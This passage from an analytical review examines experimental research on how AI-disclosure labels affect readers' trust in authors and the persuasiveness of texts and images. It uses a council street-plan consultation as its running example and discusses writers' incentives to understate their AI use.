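Trust fell most in personal messages. In the other five kinds of text it fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and descriptions did not differ significantly from any of the other four. Participants also rated the authors as less competent than before, but this fall was smaller in personal, persuasive and imaginative texts than in descriptions. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in some of these texts, but their model only compares them with descriptions.

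On the same reading of the results, trust in a description's author fell by about 0.17 points for each additional 10 percentage points of AI. The total drop was about 0.1 points at a share of 10% and about 1.6 points at 100%. The model fits a straight line, so it cannot show whether people object only above some threshold, but their written comments hint that they do. Of the 183 comments that described the AI use as appropriate, 68% concerned shares below 50%, while 75% of the 103 complaints about a lack of human effort concerned shares of 50% or more.

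A resident's comment on the street plan is closest to writing that persuades, and the council's plan to writing that explores or describes. Trust fell most for a different kind of text, but a loss of 0.8 points on this scale is still considerable.

The experiment may overstate the effect of an ordinary label. Participants learned about the AI after they had formed an opinion, whereas readers see a label at the top of a text before they form one. Participants then answered the same questions again immediately, which may also have encouraged them to change their ratings. All of them were in Japan, and readers elsewhere may have different expectations of a letter or a report.

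The researchers had also deceived the participants, because an AI model had written every text, apart from small corrections, and the highlighted sentences were chosen at random. Participants still found reasons for the supposed division of labour, and one felt that "AI took charge of the technical side while the human handled the emotional side". Highlights can apparently lead readers to see differences between sentences from the same source.

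### Editing, drafting and the wording of a label

The percentage of a text attributed to AI does not show whether AI corrected sentences or wrote new ones. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied these uses separately in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* They collected 407 short essays and stories from people who had written alone, used ChatGPT only to edit their own drafts, or had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of these texts, and about half of the raters knew how the writer had used AI.

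Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the first draft lowered the quality ratings of both essays and stories. Disclosing that it had edited the text lowered the ratings of stories but made no significant difference to those of essays. Raters seem to have accepted help with the wording of an argument but expected storytellers to choose their own words. The experiment did not test how readers judge writers who take only ideas from the AI and write the text themselves.

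Ratings fell modestly. Raters confident in their own writing gave AI-drafted essays 0.32 fewer stars out of five when they knew about the AI, and less confident raters gave 0.23 fewer. Most of the fall for AI-drafted texts came from people who knew little about ChatGPT. Similarly, in Nakano and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated their own AI skills more highly lowered their opinion of the author less.

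Raters also disagreed more about the same essay when they knew that ChatGPT had drafted it. If a council divides 400 comments among several officials, a resident who discloses an AI draft may do well or badly depending on which official reads it.

A single word in an AI label can affect how readers judge a news story. Merle, Schneider and Krueger, in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), showed 415 people in the United States a short story about a clothing trend. A label beside the headline described it as "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated", and a footnote explained the term. Readers rated how believable, accurate and authentic the story was from 1 to 7.

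| Label | Average credibility of the story |
|---|---|
| AI-influenced | 5.03 |
| AI-assisted | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.85 |

The labels did not detectably change the publisher's credibility. Readers trusted the news agency Reuters more than a marketing company's blog (5.21 against 4.61), whatever the label. A good reputation might similarly protect a council that labels a single document, although few readers know Reuters the way residents know their council.

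Every version of the story in the experiment had a label, so the results cannot show whether "AI-influenced" made the story less credible. The researchers also excluded about a tenth of the people they recruited because they could not remember which label they had seen, so the results describe attentive readers. These readers may have reacted sensibly to the footnotes, since the three terms stood for different amounts of human control over the text.

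*Feeling iffy about generative AI*, a conjoint experiment with 683 respondents, found that every kind of AI disclosure lowered trust in news, even when the use of AI was limited. The effect varied with people's politics and their attitudes to AI. When a label is vague, readers guess what the AI did. University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes research in which participants guessed how much of an article came from AI. Those who guessed a larger share found the article less credible. Some may have guessed higher because they already disliked the article, but a label that specifies the AI's task would still leave readers less to guess.

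### Less effort, less sincerity, less human judgement

Readers draw conclusions about a writer from a label that describes how the text was made. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divide these conclusions into three. People first see the use of AI as a departure from how the work is normally done. They then infer that the writer is less committed, because she seems to have handed over the effort and responsibility. Finally, they find her less authentic, because the result may no longer express her own judgement and values.

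Schilke and Reimann found these concerns in written interviews. They then ran an experiment in which disclosing AI use lowered all three perceptions, which in turn lowered trust. They expected readers to be less consistent about competence. A reader may think that a person can do more with an AI system, or that she depends on it because she is less capable, and can't tell from the label which is true.

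The comments that Nakano and colleagues collected show how differently people explain a lower rating:

| Reason for a lower rating | Comments |
|---|---|
| The author seemed less credible or expert | 144 |
| The style seemed mechanical or unnatural | 132 |
| The author had made too little effort | 103 |
| AI was out of place in this kind of text | 82 |
| The text had lost its warmth or sincerity | 71 |

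Doubts about expertise were most common for descriptive and exploratory texts. One participant pointed out that nobody could tell whether the author had verified information the AI supplied. Complaints about lost sincerity and unsuitable use were most common for persuasive texts, which included an apology letter, and for personal texts. Readers' objections therefore seem to depend on what a text should prove about its author, and whether it still proves this if a machine helped to write it.

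### Which inferences are sound for a civic proposal

Residents can reasonably doubt how much human judgement went into the council's street plan and how well it was checked. If officials asked an AI system for a plan and accepted the one-way street it proposed, residents should want to know whether any official considered the alternatives. The warmth of the prose hardly matters, and writing the plan faster does not make it worse, provided someone spent enough time examining it.

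A resident's comment has a different purpose. If she needs a dropped kerb outside the clinic, her request deserves the same attention whether she spent two hours or two minutes on the letter. The effort inference used to have some basis here, because few people would write a long letter about something trivial. AI makes length and polish weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels, so officials are right to read less into them. But this applies to every letter, labelled or not, and gives officials no reason to doubt that the kerb is needed.

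Sincerity matters more in a consultation, but the share of words written by AI is a poor guide to it. AI wrote 70% of the words in the resident's comment, but three of its four points were her own. A reader who infers from "70%" that most of the opinion came from a machine is mistaken.

This mistake would do the most harm to people who need help with writing. Suppose 100 of the 400 comments come from residents who write in a second language, and 60 of them use AI, as do 60 of the other 300 residents. If officials give every labelled comment two-thirds of the usual weight, the second-language group loses 20% of its influence and the others lose 7%. Most of the officials would be dismayed by this difference.

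It is less clear whether readers treat second-language writers this way. Nakano and colleagues suggest that readers may be more understanding if a writer explains that she used AI to overcome a language barrier, but they did not test this. In Li and colleagues' study, disclosing AI edits did not significantly lower an essay's ratings, which is somewhat encouraging. However, all the writers had English as their main language, and the raters judged essays by strangers instead of requests from people who wanted something.

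Research on trust in people is less encouraging. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people disclosed using AI only for proofreading. This does not necessarily contradict the result for essays, because a reader can think an essay is just as good as before and still trust its writer a little less.

AI help may also improve a text enough to outweigh the label's effect on its ratings. In Li and colleagues' study, AI-drafted texts received higher ratings than texts people wrote alone, and may have kept some of this advantage after disclosure. The writers chose whether to use AI, so the gap could reflect differences between the writers. Still, someone who struggles to write in English may have to choose between a labelled comment that officials understand and an unlabelled one that they misread.

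A council could find out how its own officials react to AI labels by giving them the same request with different statements about AI use attached. "AI corrected my English. The request is mine" might not count against a resident at all, or it might count against them at least as much as a bare "AI-assisted". The council should find this out before it asks residents to label their comments.

### The incentive to understate

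Writers who expect readers to judge them more harshly for using AI have a reason not to disclose it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that did not. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. The difference appeared with different wordings of the disclosure, and with both voluntary and compulsory disclosure.

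A compulsory rule therefore does not remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. It could still treat writers more equally if everyone obeyed it, but it is hard to check whether they do. When some writers disclose and others do not, only the honest ones are penalised. In Li and colleagues' study, AI-drafted essays made up a smaller share of the top 10% and top 20% when raters knew how each essay had been written. If residents competed for a small neighbourhood grant, one who disclosed an AI draft could lose to one who had used AI in the same way and said nothing.

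Writers can benefit from how they label AI use without lying outright. Based on the figures in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, a publisher might gain more than a point of credibility by calling a story "influenced" instead of "generated", and few readers could say where the boundary between the two terms lies. With percentages, a writer can choose a favourable way of counting. If the results from Japan applied, a writer who reported 20% instead of 70% for a description would be trusted about 0.85 points more. Writers can also start treating the percentage as a target, as those who tested HaLLMark seem to have done.

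Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people in the United States to each imagine one situation in which a writer had used AI and no rule prohibited it. Some imagined being the writer and others a reader, and all answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The situations varied in whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort she made, whether she steered the AI towards a definite goal, and how much of its text she used directly.

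Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. Odds are the number of people who say yes for each one who says no, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If 80% of readers said yes (odds of 4), about 45% of writers would have (odds of 0.81).

The gap depended on who led the work. Because of how Fang and colleagues built their model, the 79.7% applies to cases where the writer let the AI lead. When the writer steered the AI towards a definite goal, writers' odds in the model were less than 5% below readers'. Readers thought disclosure more necessary when the AI had led, whereas writers, if anything, thought it less necessary. The two groups therefore disagree most about the texts readers most want labelled, such as a street plan that an official requested in one line and barely changed.

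The writer's effort made no significant difference to whether people thought she should disclose AI use. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about laziness in the Japanese study, because the questions differed. People may think less of a writer who made no effort without believing she has more to disclose.

These were imagined situations, and people may behave worse than they say they would. Participants who wanted to appear honest had a reason to favour disclosure, especially when they imagined themselves as the writer. Fang and colleagues therefore expect the true gap to be larger. Some writers will also understate their AI use in good faith, because people are poor at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot.

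### The cost of being found out

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed people's use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. The two researchers therefore advise in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* that openness may be the better policy.

Two sets of preliminary results, both presented at a conference in August 2025, had similar findings. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) tested how 997 participants responded to AI bylines and to learning afterwards that a publisher had concealed its use of AI. Naming AI as the author, or as co-author with a person, made no significant difference to how credible, readable or useful participants found the news. When they learned of the concealment afterwards, they found both the article and the source less credible.

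In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long studied 1,500 US adults who saw social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Openly labelling the posts as AI-assisted made them less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. Discovering the AI use later damaged trust in the CDC more than the open label did. Participants in the late-discovery group read that the CDC "had been caught", so they reacted to an accusation of dishonesty as well as to the AI. News of undisclosed AI use often comes as an accusation, but a council that corrected its own omission in neutral words might lose less trust.

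Whether the threat of discovery keeps writers honest depends on how likely it is. Let *d* be the trust a writer loses by disclosing, *e* the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. If she cares only about trust, concealment pays on average when

*q* × *e* < *d*

If exposure harms the resident twice as much as disclosing her AI use would, she gains by concealing it if the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a single comment on a street plan, the chance is far lower. Detectors are unreliable, officials have little time, and people in Long's health experiment did not suspect AI in unlabelled professional material. The resident also has less to lose than an agency that depends on public trust every day.

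A council has a stronger self-interested reason to disclose its use of AI than the people who write to it do. Several people usually know how the council produced a document, and a journalist or resident can ask for the records. If it hides its use of AI in 20 documents a year and each has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A single discovery could make residents doubt the other 19 as well.

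The council would do better to make it safer for residents to be honest about using AI than to threaten them with exposure. It could ask everyone, including those who wrote without AI, the same short question about what type of help they had. Officials could then sort the 400 comments without seeing the answers. They would look at the answers only afterwards, for example to count how many residents had taken their main point from a chatbot.

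## Whether AI labels change what readers believe

A resident may think less of a neighbour for using AI to write a comment but still be persuaded by it, so readers' ratings of an author don't show whether a label changed their beliefs about the issue. Experiments on written arguments suggest that an AI label may make a text seem slightly less accurate but does little to make it less persuasive. Labels on images have clearer effects on belief, and they can also change how people judge unlabelled images.

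### One message under three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes a political argument less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words arguing for one of four proposals, for instance that colleges should pay their athletes. The researchers chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages had a chance to persuade. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the messages, supporting each with expert evidence and a quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors.

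In Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, some participants were told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some that it came from a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about its origin. They rated their support for the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. The preprint reports the averages for each group.

| Stated author | Rise in support | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
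|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise in support by an estimated 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, it would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Compared with the human-expert label, the AI label could have reduced the rise by up to 2.9 points. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human-expert label.

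Doubt about the labels does not explain the result, because 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it. This figure is somewhat high because, according to the preprint's appendix, people passed the belief check if they had not questioned who wrote the message until the researchers asked. Even when Gallegos and colleagues left out everyone who failed the check, the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label.

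The label in this experiment presented the AI system as an authority. Participants picked a number from 1 to 10 to choose which of several "expert AI models" they would read. The experiment does not show how readers would respond if a council presented its system as a contributor, with a label such as "An AI system suggested this. Residents decide." The word "expert" may also have hidden an effect of the word "AI". If "AI" made a message 3 points less persuasive and "expert" made it 3 points more persuasive, the combined label would appear to have no effect. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

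The experiment also could not show whether a label reduces over-trust. Testing that requires some messages that readers should reject, but the researchers had removed the known errors from the messages they used. If the label had made these messages less persuasive, readers would have given less weight to sound evidence.

### A British article with a ChatGPT label

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a more representative sample of 3,861 British adults, from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses. In mid-2024, each participant read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

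The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 3.2% of the range. The label did not detectably change support for the policy or people's general concern about misinformation online.

In the American experiment, messages with the AI label scored only 0.4 points out of 100 lower on accuracy than messages without a label. The word "expert" may explain part of the difference from the British result, and familiarity with AI may explain another part. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Among them, the label lowered the article's accuracy rating by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the others (calculated from the published effects). About 39% of the American participants used a chatbot at least once a week. Wang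 and colleagues cite a survey from the same period in which only 7% of the UK public used ChatGPT weekly. If unfamiliarity caused much of the British effect, the effect may have shrunk since.

The result for policy support is limited evidence on whether labels weaken persuasion, because Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after all participants had read a version of the article. The article may not have changed anyone's mind, in which case the label could not have made it less persuasive. The researchers suggest that support for such a policy depends on settled political views. The American experiment is better evidence on persuasion because it measured support before and after.

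### Doubting a text and still following it

Readers could find a text less accurate and still move towards its conclusion by about the same amount, partly because a small drop in perceived accuracy may reduce persuasion too little to detect. In the American experiment, unlabelled messages scored 63.9 for accuracy and raised support by 9.35 points. If a message's effect is proportional to how accurate people think it is, a label that lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1 points, as in Britain, would reduce the rise in support by only 0.6 points. Gallegos and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a difference of 3 points, and they would have needed about 25 times as many to detect one of 0.6.

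People can also judge a reason separately from the person who gives it. If a comment labelled as AI-written points out that delivery vans block the pavement every morning, a resident who has seen the vans does not need to trust the writer. The American messages cited bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which readers may trust regardless of who wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues think that this factual style may have limited the label's effect, and that a personal or emotional appeal might become less persuasive if readers knew a machine wrote it. They also cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably match how much the messages changed their views.

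*From AI labels to trust* and *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* report similar results from experiments with video. In both, an AI label made videos seem less authentic but did not directly change people's trust in them or intention to share them.

Labels sometimes weaken persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

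A broader comparison suggests that any general penalty for AI communicators is small. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI changed people's intentions less. An average over so many settings can hide cases where the source matters a lot, which may include health advice.

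### The wording of the label

A label can describe how someone made a text or image, or it can warn that the content may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The table compares three of the first experiment's labels with no label.

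| Label | Belief in the post's claim | Stated willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | 0.14 standard deviations lower | No clear change |
| "Manipulated" | 0.27 standard deviations lower | Lower |
| "False" | 0.23 standard deviations lower | Lower |

In the second experiment, a label that combined both messages (the image was AI-generated and could mislead people) lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Adding a warning to the AI label therefore seems to help, but the combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

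Participants treated "AI-generated" as a hint about truth, even though it describes only how someone made the image. On average, they said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. Reading the label this way helped them because all the images were misleading. They might have doubted accurate images just as much, but the experiments included none.

A more detailed label is not necessarily more effective. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the detailed labels more transparent, but the level of detail did not change how much they engaged with the images. They engaged with and trusted the images more when little was at stake. If a council replaces "AI-assisted" on a plan with an exact account of what the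 system did, residents may find the label more transparent without treating the plan any differently.

### Effects on texts without a label

A notice on one item can also change how people judge the items around it. Some of the evidence comes from misinformation warnings and may not apply to AI labels.

| Effect | Type of notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Implied truth effect | Misinformation warnings on some items | Items without a warning seem more credible |
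| Implied authenticity effect | "AI-generated" or "Misleading" labels on some images | Images without a label seem slightly more authentic |
| Replicant Effect | Statements that AI wrote a text | People trust the text less if they think human and AI texts are mixed |

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research on the implied truth effect, in which readers trust unmarked items more when other items carry warnings, in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. The effect persists even after researchers explain to participants how they chose which items to label. A reader may assume that somebody has checked everything and that an item without a warning has passed. Some increase in trust is reasonable, but it is a mistake to assume that every unmarked item is true. If 40 of 100 news items are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of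 the false ones, 20 of the remaining 80 are still false. The chance that an unmarked item is false therefore falls from 40% to 25%.

A missing AI label should change a reader's trust much less than a label should, because it is only indirect evidence about accuracy. In the invented city with 1,000 proposals, if a third of the AI drafts carried a label, the chance of a serious error in an unlabelled proposal would be 9.2%, only slightly lower than the 9.6% for all proposals.

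Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels on some images make unlabelled images seem more authentic. In their preprint, 877 people in Germany each viewed twelve Instagram-style posts. One group saw "AI-generated" labels, another saw "Misleading" labels and a third saw none. Exposure to labels made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, by about a fifth as much as a label lowered the perceived authenticity of the image it was on. These small gains can add up when labels are rare. If one post in ten carried a label and the ratio stayed the same, the other nine would together gain about 1.8 times as much as the labelled post lost. However, the ratio may well change with the number of labels. People can also think an image is authentic without believing the claim beside it.

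The Replicant Effect comes from work by Jakesch and colleagues (2019) on Airbnb profiles. As Mitrevska and colleagues describe it, participants saw the same human-written profiles attributed to either a human or AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. One possible reason is that a mix lets readers compare hosts. If every host uses AI, a reader learns little about a particular host from its use, but if some hosts write their own profiles, the reader may wonder why this one didn't.

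A set of 400 comments, some with an AI label, is a mixture of this kind. Residents who disclose their use of AI could therefore lose trust, while those who say nothing gain a little. Labeling every comment, including those "written without AI", would mean no one has to guess what a missing label means, but it would make the mixture even more obvious.

Researchers do not agree on what people assume when they see no label. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that an "AI-generated" label made short online content seem less valuable, while a "human-made" label added nothing compared with no label. Its explanation is that people assume a human made the content unless they learn otherwise. But in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, only 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, while 31% thought AI had and the rest were unsure. What people assume may depend on the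 type of content, and readers may be growing more suspicious as AI text becomes more common.

### Wrong and missing labels

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's Another Doom I Haven't Thought About*, asked 1,354 people to judge claims shown with images. AI labels lowered belief in false claims with AI-generated images. But participants also relied too much on the labels. They became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

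These people made mistakes even when the labels were correct, because they judged whether a claim was true by whether AI had made the content. Someone can illustrate a true claim with an AI image or a false one with a photograph. Similarly, residents who scrutinise the AI summary might accept an engineer's traffic count too readily because it carries no AI label.

Wittenberg and colleagues warn that incorrect labels on reliable content, caused by a faulty detector or a false statement from the person who posted it, could reduce trust in authentic information. Readers may have little chance of noticing that a label is wrong. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. A signal that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees was stronger with wrong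 labels than with no labels.

Participants may have noticed the mismatch from the picture, because the researchers had deliberately selected AI faces that people in an earlier test recognised as artificial. The signal is therefore limited evidence that people can sense a wrong label, and it does not show that anyone rejected the label. A paragraph about parking gives readers even fewer clues about whether AI made it than a face does.

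Readers may not adjust their trust in AI text when it has no label. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared posts written by people with posts that AI had actually altered, without telling readers which were which. The AI's involvement had no significant effect on trust. The paper distinguishes requests that only restyle a text from requests that add new content. New content can make a post seem more credible even though nobody has verified it and readers cannot see where it came from. For example, an official might ask an AI system to make a paragraph about deliveries "more convincing", and the system might add a plausible figure that appears in none of the comments.

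### From a survey to a vote

The participants in the American and British text experiments each read one text alone, on a subject the researchers had chosen, and had no stake in the outcome. Residents at the street meeting know the street and some of the authors, and they have to live with the result. They may have firmer views than the Americans had on paying college athletes, so a single text, labelled or not, would probably move them less. A label might matter more for claims they can't check from experience, such as a forecast of traffic in ten years.

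In a vote, residents also compare proposals, so an effect too small for a survey to detect could decide the outcome. Suppose residents split evenly between two plans, and the gap between each resident's ratings of the plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a label lowers everyone's rating of one plan by 1.7 points, about the largest effect consistent with the American results, that plan loses by 46.6% to 53.4%. Labelling only some plans could widen this gap if the unlabelled plans gain credibility. The Replicant Effect also suggests a wider gap, since residents would be choosing between texts that they know to be mixed.

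At a meeting, the most useful effect of a label may be that it prompts residents to question whoever presents a plan. Measuring average opinions would miss this effect. Suppose 60 residents attend, and a line at the top of the summary ("An AI system wrote this from 400 comments") raises each person's chance of asking who has read the originals from 1% to 3%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them asks rises from 45% to 84%. Hardly anyone behaves differently, but the residents are much more likely to learn that nobody compared the summary with the comments. Someone would still have to read the comments to find the request for a dropped kerb.

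Nobody appears to have tested whether a label that presents an AI system as a contributor changes how people vote. It also seems to be unknown whether stating the AI share changes how persuasive a text is, since the Japanese experiment with percentages measured opinions of the author. To test these labels, researchers could ask people to vote between two plans, one with a serious mistake, and give them time to question a person who knows how the plans came about. Different groups would see no label, "expert AI", "AI contributor, residents decide" or "70% of the words come from an AI draft". The researchers would need to put each label on the sound plan as often as on the flawed one to tell better judgement from general distrust. About 385 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in votes for the flawed plan, provided the participants voted independently.
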